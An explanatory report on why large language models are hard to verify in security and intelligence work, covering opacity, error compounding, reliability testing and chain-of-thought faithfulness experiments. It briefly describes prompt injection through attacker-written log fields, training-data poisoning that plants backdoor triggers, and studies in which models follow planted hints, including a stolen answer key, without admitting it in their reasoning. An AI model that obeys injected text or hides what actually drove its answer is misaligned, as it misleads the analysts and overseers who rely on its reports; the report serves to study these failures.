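# The opacity and unreliable reasoning of large language models in security work

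## How language models produce answers and why they are called black boxes

A large language model is a neural network, made of many connected units that each do simple arithmetic. Developers train it to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Intelligence analysts, cyber defenders and military planners use them to summarise reports, sort alerts, write code and compare courses of action, and the best models of late 2026 are very capable at such work. However, nobody can fully verify how a model reached a given answer. Language models are called "black boxes" because people can see the input and the output but not the process between them.

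The gap creates three problems for security work. The reasoning behind an answer may stay hidden, a wrong step early in a long inference can lead to a wrong conclusion, and developers who add new knowledge to a model can damage knowledge it already had. All three affect whether anyone can show that a model is reliable enough for the job.

### From a log entry to an answer

In a simple example from cyber defence, an analyst pastes a line from a company's server log into a language model and asks whether it shows an intrusion. The log is a running record of events on the server, and this line records that the account "backup-svc" logged in from a foreign address at 03:12 after fourteen failed attempts.

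Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The network then passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the result. Most large models have billions of them and, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), some have trillions. Whatever the model has learned about logins is spread across many parameters, so no single one holds a rule such as "many failures followed by a success are suspicious".

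*On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (Pizard, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how training sets the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text (15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3) and gradually adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The developer then trains the model on a much smaller set of instructions with correct responses, and finally trains it to produce outputs that people prefer.

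The result of the arithmetic is a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

This is the probability of the next token, wᵢ, given all the tokens before it. For the log entry, the model might assign 0.7 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and the remaining 0.1 to all other tokens. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. If it always picks the most probable token, the same input should give the same output. Popular tools such as ChatGPT generally sample instead, drawing tokens in proportion to their probabilities. With the figures above, about one run in five would start with "No", but an analyst who asks only once would not see that the answer varies.

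When the analyst asks for only a yes or no, the model produces its verdict in a single pass through its neural network. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer, spreads the work over many passes. For example, the model might write that fourteen failed logins suggest password guessing, that a backup account normally logs in from inside the network, and that this login succeeded, so it is probably an intrusion. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so an early step can make the later ones better or worse.

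Users first obtained such chains of reasoning by asking for them. A reasoning model writes a long one by default because its developer has trained it to do so with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens outputs that score well. Pizard and colleagues report significant gains from this in mathematics, logic and programming, and note a dispute over whether the process is "true" reasoning. An analyst triaging alerts can ask whether the model's next verdict will be right without settling that dispute.

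### Three kinds of opacity

A model is opaque when people cannot tell why it gave an answer. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, uses three sources of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell identified in 2016: deliberate concealment, users' lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how a system computes and how people think. Language models in security work call for a slightly different list. Lack of technical knowledge is the easiest of the three to fix, because an employer can train its staff. Language models also add a new source of opacity, because they write out reasons for their answers that may be false.

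The simplest kind of opacity is non-disclosure. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024) note in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* that OpenAI, citing competition and safety, withheld the architecture, data and training method of GPT-4, then its newest model. Pizard and colleagues point out that some products do not show the full chain of thought, and that a deployed system may change over time. An analyst who got a sound verdict in March may therefore be querying a different model in June.

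Disclosure would fix this, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that organisations could disclose far more than they do. Even when nobody can explain the algorithm itself, its operator can often publish its objectives or training data, and may cite technical complexity to avoid accountability. The argument is weaker in security work because, as Debar and colleagues observe, attackers who have the training data can use it to prepare harmful examples. Disclosing the information confidentially to an inspector would largely avoid that problem.

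Even when a model's parameters are available, people do not understand them. An analyst with every weight and a record of every calculation behind the "Yes" would have billions of unlabelled numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's internal state as lists of raw numbers that are opaque to a human reader. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) separates the opacity of training, which better records could often reduce, from the opacity of representation, the way a network encodes knowledge in its numbers. It describes the opacity of representation as irreducible.

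Calling the opacity of language models "irreducible" now looks too strong. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers can understand most neurons, the individual units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. In a companion to that essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in detail that neurons are predictable and can be described briefly. However, knowing what most neurons do is not yet enough to explain a model's verdict on a particular log entry, and teams at two large laboratories have adopted less ambitious goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the Anthropic team, whose long-term aim was to understand networks fully, now prioritizes work that should help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change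 a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Anyone can read a chain of thought, unlike the numbers inside the model. But the model generates it token by token, just as it does the answer, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it lists what actually determined the verdict. The text may focus on the fourteen failed logins when the deciding factor was the name of the country, or the analyst's passing remark that the account had caused trouble before. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reports what actually determined the answer, and experiments have shown that faithfulness can be low. Lindsey warns that as models become more capable, they may do more of the work internally, without it ever appearing in the text.

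If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can keep a fixed copy of the model, run it as often as they like, read every chain of thought in full and inspect the parameters, although the training data may well stay private. An agency that runs such a model on its own machines still faces two problems that no contract or disclosure rule can remove: people only partly understand the parameters, and the model's written reasoning may not match what produced its answer.

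### Capability and reliability

Opacity would matter less if tests could establish how often a model is right, but that depends on whether they measure capability, reliability or robustness. Capability is the best a model can do, and one success is enough to demonstrate it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) adopts a definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when circumstances change, including beyond the conditions the system was meant for. A model that finds one intrusion that every human missed has shown capability. It is reliable if it handles ordinary log lines correctly day after day, and robust if it still does so when a supplier changes the date format.

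*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure is dangerous. It divides reliability into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness, predictability (whether stated confidence matches actual success) and safety (here meaning only that failures stay limited in severity). All four are independent of capability, so a very capable system can be less reliable than a modest one working within its limits.

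Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are predictable. For example, two models might each judge nine log entries in ten correctly, but one always fails on logins through a particular remote-access service, while the other fails at random. A security team can make good use of the first model by sending every login from that service to a human, but it can't tell in advance which of the second model's judgments need review.

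Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) set stricter terms in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They say a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. They also judge the reasoning as well as the answer. A right answer reached through an invalid chain of thought counts as a failure, but a system that detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person has behaved reliably. Rabanser and colleagues do not require valid reasoning; their metrics cover outcomes, actions, costs and stated confidence.

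The right standard depends on whether anyone can check the answer. An investigator can often confirm a verdict on a log entry within hours, and a long record of correct verdicts may then be enough to justify trusting the model. An estimate of what a foreign government intends may go unconfirmed for years. An unfaithful chain of thought does the most harm in such cases, because the reader has little besides the reasoning by which to judge the estimate.

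### Giving a model new knowledge

A model's built-in knowledge is limited to its training text. If the company moved its backups to a foreign data centre last week, the 03:12 login may be routine, but the model's parameters don't reflect the move. The team can give the model newer information in several ways, which differ mainly in whether they change the parameters.

| Method | What happens | Existing parameters |
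|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or continued pretraining | The developer trains on a large body of new text | Change |
| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the finished model further on a smaller set of data | Change |
| Knowledge editing | A targeted adjustment replaces one fact and should leave the rest alone | Change, ideally very little |
| Adapters | Small new modules learn the material beside the original network | Usually stay fixed; new ones join them |
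| Retrieval | A search tool places relevant documents in the model's input | Stay fixed |

Some of these methods need too much text to teach a model last week's news. Continued pretraining often takes more than 100 billion tokens, and its standard form works poorly on small collections, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). Fine-tuning needs less, but Song, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* that the team must repeat it whenever the facts change. Knowledge editing works on much smaller units. According to *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), an edit often consists of a subject, a relation and an object, which here might be "backup-svc", "logs in from" and "Frankfurt".

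Retrieval gives a model documents to draw on without changing its network. Song and colleagues write this as y = M(x, R(x, K); θ), where the model M, with fixed parameters θ, produces the answer y from the question x and whatever the search R finds in the document collection K. Updating the model's knowledge then means updating a file, but the answers depend on the collection and the search. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed.

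Methods that change a model's parameters risk knowledge interference, in which adding something new damages existing knowledge or behaviour. An informal name for this is "parameter confusion", but research papers usually call it interference or, where the model loses what it had learned before, catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, call such forgetting a routine effect of writing new knowledge into a model's weights. It happens because networks do not store each fact separately, so an adjustment that makes a new statement more probable also changes numbers on which older statements depend. It is still unclear how far this can be avoided. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explores the hypothesis that forgetting is at least partly a side effect of poorly organised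 internal representations, in which case better ones would reduce it.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sets out competing explanations that predict different patterns of damage. Fine-tuning may teach the model to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge, in which case any unfamiliar facts would do similar harm. New facts may compete with old ones for limited room, in which case the damage would be broad and grow with the number of new facts. Or new and old facts may overlap inside the network, in which case the harm would fall mainly on existing knowledge that most resembles the new facts. If so, training a model to accept one foreign address as legitimate could make its verdicts on the most similar addresses less reliable, and an intruder could use one of those addresses.

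### What makes a domain security-sensitive

A domain is security-sensitive when an error or a deceived system can kill people, expose secrets or open critical systems to attack. The severity of these errors changes what counts as good performance. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the worst cases. A system that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining one per cent. Unpredictability also causes practical problems before anything goes wrong. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats opacity as both an operational and an ethical risk, since it can lower users' trust, weaken their control and make it negligent to use the system at all.

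In security work, attackers also choose some of the model's inputs. For example, the user name logged in a failed login is whatever the intruder typed, so a model that reads the log also reads that text, which may contain words meant to sway its verdict. Debar and colleagues distinguish such manipulation, whose effect normally ends with the session, from the poisoning of training or fine-tuning data, whose effect lasts. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a certain trigger appears in the input. Debar and colleagues also distinguish robustness against deliberate attack from robustness under ordinary variation. The metrics of Rabanser and colleagues cover natural variation and accidental faults but not attacks, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will withstand an adversary who searches for the rare input on which it fails.

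Secrecy limits who can look for such failures. An agency cannot freely publish its logs, its sources or the cases its model got wrong, so outside researchers have to work with substitutes. Test methods may also stay secret, because the White House memorandum provides for their publication only "where appropriate". Developers are secretive too. An agency may not know what went into its model, and the developer may not know what the agency uses it for.

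Facts in security work change quickly. Attackers switch addresses and tools, military units move, and a correct answer can be wrong a week later, so the model needs constant updates. Retrieval supplies them without changing the model's parameters, but an opponent can plant text in any new document. Fine-tuning avoids relying on documents at the moment of use, but it brings back the risk of interference and adds the risk of poisoned training data. By Pan and colleagues' criteria, evidence of reliability holds only for the configuration that produced it, so either kind of update means testing the affected parts again.

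## What theory says about long chains of inference and about testing them

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, and an agency may need thousands of tests to show that the model's error rate is low. Both facts follow from elementary probability, but the calculations usually assume that errors are independent. Language models' errors often are not, so the results need to be compared with measurements.

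### How errors compound

Suppose that investigating the "backup-svc" login takes 100 steps, such as reading a log line, tracing an address to its owner or ruling out a scheduled job. The model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the conclusion. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting all n of them right is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = pⁿ

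If a model is 99 per cent accurate on each step, it gets a chain of 100 steps right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To get the whole chain right 99 per cent of the time, it would need 99.99 per cent accuracy on each step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this formula from two explicit assumptions, that steps fail independently and that the final answer is right only if every step is. The second assumption is often too strict. A model that misreads the time of one failed login may still be right about the intrusion, because the other thirteen failed logins support the same conclusion.

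The result also depends on what counts as a step. In a common pessimistic argument, every token is a step, so a model with 99 per cent accuracy per token would write 1,000 tokens without error about once in 23,000 attempts. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens are real decisions, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. This is a good reason not to count tokens, but an investigation with 100 real decisions can still go wrong at any of them.

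If errors at different steps are not independent, a chain can succeed more or less often than independence would predict. If the model misunderstands the case in one run out of 100 and gets every step of that run wrong, its error rate per step is 1 per cent, but 99 per cent of its chains succeed. If every run instead contains exactly one mistake, at a random step out of 100, the error rate per step is again 1 per cent, but no chain succeeds. One can therefore infer little about the accuracy of a chain from the accuracy of single steps without also knowing how the errors cluster.

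Lengthening a task can also make its individual steps harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open reasoning models a chain of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by the next number in one list and adds the next number in another. Every 24-step problem was also the first half of a 48-step problem, so the opening steps were identical. In a pilot with 100 problems and eight runs of each, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 when it continued to step 48. In a later experiment, most of the loss came from the longer lists, which added only 144 tokens to the input. The second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right about 31 percentage points less often when Zhao extended the problems from 48 to 96 steps.

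Measuring p on the short problems and raising it to the power n would have overestimated success on the long ones. Both models are small by late-2026 standards and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest models, but it would be risky to assume that they are free of it.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The main objection to the simple formula is that models notice and repair mistakes. A reasoning model may write that a login came from Frankfurt, reread the log and correct itself before reaching a verdict. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the chance that the model repairs it in time. Each step then leaves an error behind with probability e(1 − r), and the chain succeeds with probability

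P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With e = 0.01, r = 0.8 and n = 100, the probability of success is about 0.82, compared with 0.37 without repair. Repair slows the decline but doesn't stop it, and at 1,000 steps the probability is about 0.14.

A high r is hard to achieve because repair involves several tasks. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting that a solution contains an error, finding the first wrong step, and producing a corrected solution. If a repair needs all three and the model manages each 90 per cent of the time, r is only about 0.73, and the 100-step chain succeeds 76 per cent of the time.

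The formula also leaves out the chance that a model rechecking its work will make a correct step wrong, so more checking by the same model does not always help. If the model spoils one in 200 correct steps, the chance of success in the example above falls from 0.82 to about 0.50.

Evidence on how well models repair their own reasoning is mixed. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes earlier findings that models often struggle to correct themselves without outside information. But in its own tests, asking a model to revisit the steps in which it had low confidence improved results overall. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by older and newer AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. The newer agents adapted to mistakes much better, while the older ones tended to repeat actions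 that had not worked. The newer agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback, which is common in intelligence work because wrong inferences are rarely flagged.

### The half-life model

If a task has no obvious steps, its length in time can take the place of n. The Oxford researcher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, given that it has not failed already. The minutes are those a skilled person would need, since agents usually work faster. Under this assumption, success decays like a radioactive substance:

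P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here T₅₀ is the agent's half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on sixteen-hour tasks. Solving the formula for a 99 per cent success rate gives a task length of T₅₀ × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, which is about one seventieth of the half-life, or seven minutes for this agent.

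Ord's data came from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long skilled people need for software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks and then records how often AI agents complete them. The exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under the exponential curve, an agent's 80 per cent horizon, the length of task it can do 80 per cent of the time, would be 0.32 of its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord judged within the margin of error. The curve fitted people less well. They succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6 per cent at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20 per cent.

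Later measurements fit the prediction less well. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With a constant hazard, its 80 per cent horizon would be almost four hours, but the measured figure was little more than one hour. The model sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy for it.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds a second number, k, to the formula:

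P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

With k = 1 this is the half-life model. With k below 1 the hazard appears to fall as the task goes on, so an agent does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. For an agent with an eight-hour half-life, the two versions give very different answers about short tasks:

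| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard (k = 1) | Longest task, falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80 per cent | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 90 per cent | 1 hour 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 99.9 per cent | 42 seconds | half a second |

The half-second figure is unreliable because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the data used to fit it. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times longer, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

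It is also unclear whether the hazard falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It would succeed on 58 per cent of two-hour tasks. Fitting a single constant hazard to that figure gives a predicted success rate of 12 per cent at eight hours, but the actual rate would be 36 per cent, because almost all the successes at that length come from the easier kind of task. The hazard therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that curves like METR's cannot rule it out. When the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, the curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises.

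Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. Zhao used them to re-examine METR's data and found evidence against a constant or falling hazard for five leading models in the older of two data sets. But this inference is valid only if the start of a long task is no harder than a short task on its own, a condition that failed in the arithmetic experiments.

The half-life model is still a reasonable way to see how quickly the demands grow when a user needs 99 per cent success instead of 50, but it can't give the failure rate of an agent that monitors a particular network. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the overall quality of the work. Since May 2026 the page has also warned that measurements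 above 16 hours are unreliable, because the tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models.

### What a test without failures can show

An agency could avoid relying on these curves by testing a model directly on the work it will do. If a model with a true failure rate of f judges n log entries, the chance that it makes no mistakes is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5 per cent once f exceeds about 3/n, so a tester who sees no mistakes can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

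A run of 300 entries with no failures therefore supports a failure rate below 1 per cent, and showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 such entries. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. METR's suite has around 230 tasks, so even an agent that completed all of them could have a failure rate of 1.3 per cent. This helps explain why METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Broken tasks would also distort the result, since one faulty task in 100 produces as many apparent failures as a model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

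The trials in the bound must be independent. Running 30 log entries 100 times each produces 3,000 results, but they provide little evidence about other entries. Similarly, fifty near-identical alerts from one misconfigured server are closer to one trial than to fifty.

The test cases must also resemble the cases the model will receive in use. If the company moves its backups abroad, the logs will contain entries unlike those in the test, and the old bound will no longer apply. An attacker who chooses the inputs is a greater problem, because even a test without errors on ordinary traffic puts no bound on the risk of a deliberately disguised intrusion. Suppose one in 1,000 disguised intrusions gets past the model. An attacker who tries 3,000 independent disguises on a private copy of the model has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly.

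### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a reliable figure for accuracy can mislead when real attacks are rare. Imagine 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks, and a model that is right 99 per cent of the time on attacks and on harmless events alike. It will correctly flag about 10 attacks. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 9,990 harmless alerts, which is about 100 false alarms. The chance that a flagged alert is a real attack is

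9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.09

An analyst who trusts the 99 per cent figure will be wrong about ten of every eleven flagged alerts. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a program that labelled every alert harmless would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but miss every attack.

For half of the flagged alerts to be real, the model could wrongly flag only about one harmless alert in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, a team would need to test the model on about 3,000 harmless alerts without a false alarm to show that. There are plenty of harmless alerts to test on but few attacks, so the miss rate is harder to measure. Even if the model caught all 10 attacks in the example, its true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

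The model may still be useful because it reduces 10,000 alerts to 110, which people can review. It becomes dangerous when software acts on each alarm automatically, for instance by cutting off a hospital's server, or when a flagged event could start a military response. A second check with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave about one false alarm and keep nearly all the real attacks. Running the same model again may not achieve this, because its errors may not be independent.

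### Voting among repeated runs

A popular way to reduce a model's mistakes is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, called self-consistency, as a majority vote over different lines of reasoning. It is based on the idea that a hard problem often has several routes to the right answer.

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, three independent runs will all be right with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and exactly two will be right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.243. The majority answer is therefore right 97.2 per cent of the time. With five independent runs, this rises to 99.1 per cent.

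This gain disappears if the runs make the same errors. A model that is always right on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth also has an accuracy of 90 per cent, but taking a majority vote of its runs doesn't improve it. Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model gets a question right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent runs is right 35 per cent of the time.

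Real models fall between these extremes. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis across METR's data, cited by Zhao, found that 83 per cent of sets of repeated runs had the same outcome throughout, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, and later experiments measure how often it occurs. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that mistakes a foreign army's exercise for preparation for war may make the same mistake every time.

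### Answers that can be checked

Most of these difficulties shrink when an independent checker can confirm the answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, found by an internal model. The conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every inference in a proof written in its formal language. A day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs so far. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

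The proof is thus opaque in almost every sense, but it is still correct. Nobody needs to know how the model found it or whether its chain of thought was faithful. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs.

OpenAI's release also showed how an unnoticed error can spread. Not all the results in its 722 manuscripts had a Lean version, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of those without one "could have issues". According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

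If a checker catches every wrong step and the model can retry each step until it passes, errors no longer accumulate, because r is effectively 1. A checker also makes low accuracy tolerable. A model that finds a valid answer in only 5 per cent of independent attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, there is no way to tell the five or so valid answers from the roughly 95 wrong ones. Checking even one intermediate result can help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rates returned to the level of the first half.

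Some security questions have checkers of this kind. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests formally verifying that a set of security policies is consistent, and argues that AI has made such work far cheaper. It estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page OpenAI proof, which the company verified in Lean in 17 hours. A team can also run a suspected exploit on an isolated machine to see whether it works. Passing a test suite is weaker evidence than a formal proof, since a program can pass every test but still fail on an input that nobody tried.

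No such procedure exists for judging what a foreign government intends. Analysts can remove some errors from the chain by checking some of the facts behind an estimate, such as whether a unit has moved or a cited report exists. But they have no checker for the last step, from the facts to the intention. Even later events may not settle the matter, because a correct warning can look wrong if it led to measures that deterred the attack.

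There are also too few such cases for statistics to fill the gap. A model that judged 20 crises in a row correctly could still have a failure rate of 14 per cent, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. That bound holds only if the 20 crises are independent trials of the same kind as the next one, which is seldom true of crises.

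## Experiments on whether a model's reasoning can be seen

When there is no independent way to check an answer, judging it by the model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning helped produce the answer. Researchers have tested this by planting clues in questions, damaging individual reasoning steps, measuring how much each step changes the likely answer, and tracing calculations inside the network. The results vary widely between models and tasks, and no method yet shows everything that influenced any one answer.

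### Hint tests

In a hint test, a researcher puts a multiple-choice question to a model twice, the second time with a clue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the clue is the likely cause, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The usual measure is

faithfulness rate = switches whose chain of thought acknowledges the clue / all switches to the suggested answer

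The advantage over ordinary use is that the researcher has supplied a cause and knows what to look for.

According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 by adding biasing features to reasoning tasks, such as attributing an answer to an authority. They found that models followed these features without mentioning them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, give the rate in the same study as under 20 per cent, so a quoted rate is clear only if it comes with the models and hints it covers. The unfaithful chains also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length was not evidence that an explanation was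 complete.

Young then ran a much larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects at exam level, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Some hints reported the opinion of a Stanford professor or said that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. Others offered an answer key obtained through unauthorised access.

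The text hints led models to switch to the suggested wrong answer 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which each have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent respectively.

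How often the written reasoning acknowledged a hint depended about as much on the kind of hint as on the model. It acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of the switches the key caused, the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent and the model's supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent. The low figure for the professor is a concern for intelligence work, because an analyst or a superior often states a view when questioning the model. If that view changes the model's estimate, the written reasoning may present the conclusion as if it came from the evidence alone.

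These percentages depend heavily on what a researcher counts as acknowledgment. For Young's main figures, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain relied on the hint. A different procedure, which searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave an average of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. For the professor's opinion it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9, presumably because a chain can mention the professor without acknowledging that the model followed the advice. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test but 39 per cent in the one by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. Some switches may also have happened by chance, since each question had only four options and each model answered each version once. Faithfulness rates are therefore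 more useful for comparing models within one test than for describing a model in general.

In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4 per cent of the 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4 per cent of cases and in neither in 11.8 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, they appeared in 93 per cent of the reasoning chains but in none of the 819 answers. The word search is crude, because it misses paraphrases and the list for one kind of hint includes "source", which a chain may contain for other reasons. Even so, a gap this large suggests that an analyst whose product shows only the final answer will miss most of the influences that the model wrote down.

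Training can widen the gap between what a model uses and what it writes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic by reinforcement learning, with a hint attached to each problem. Three quarters of the hints were correct, so the model could score about 75 per cent by copying them. As training went on, it followed wrong hints much more often but still rarely mentioned the hints. Each of four changes to the training made it mention them substantially more often, so developers can at least partly fix low faithfulness.

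A hint test can show that a chain of thought left out one important cause of the answer, but not that the rest of the chain had any effect on it. Researchers have to alter the reasoning itself to test that.

### Damaging a step

Jia and Mu tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps written before it. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. For example, they might change "a worker packs 2 boxes an hour" to "a worker packs 7 boxes an hour". They did not ask for the answer in a new message, because the model could then have worked it out again from the question.

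The model can respond to an altered step in three ways. It may continue as if the step were not there, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It may flag the mistake, or it may follow the wrong step to a wrong answer, which is error propagation. Jia and Mu altered steps a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain. In mathematics they changed a number or an operation. In other tasks they used misleading text, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer or a sentence ruling out the right one.

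Their main results are for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and are based on 21,238 continuations of 7,691 correct chains. The wrong step led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning. The table compares Gemma with two other models and gives each model's normal accuracy on each test in brackets.

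| Model | School mathematics | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
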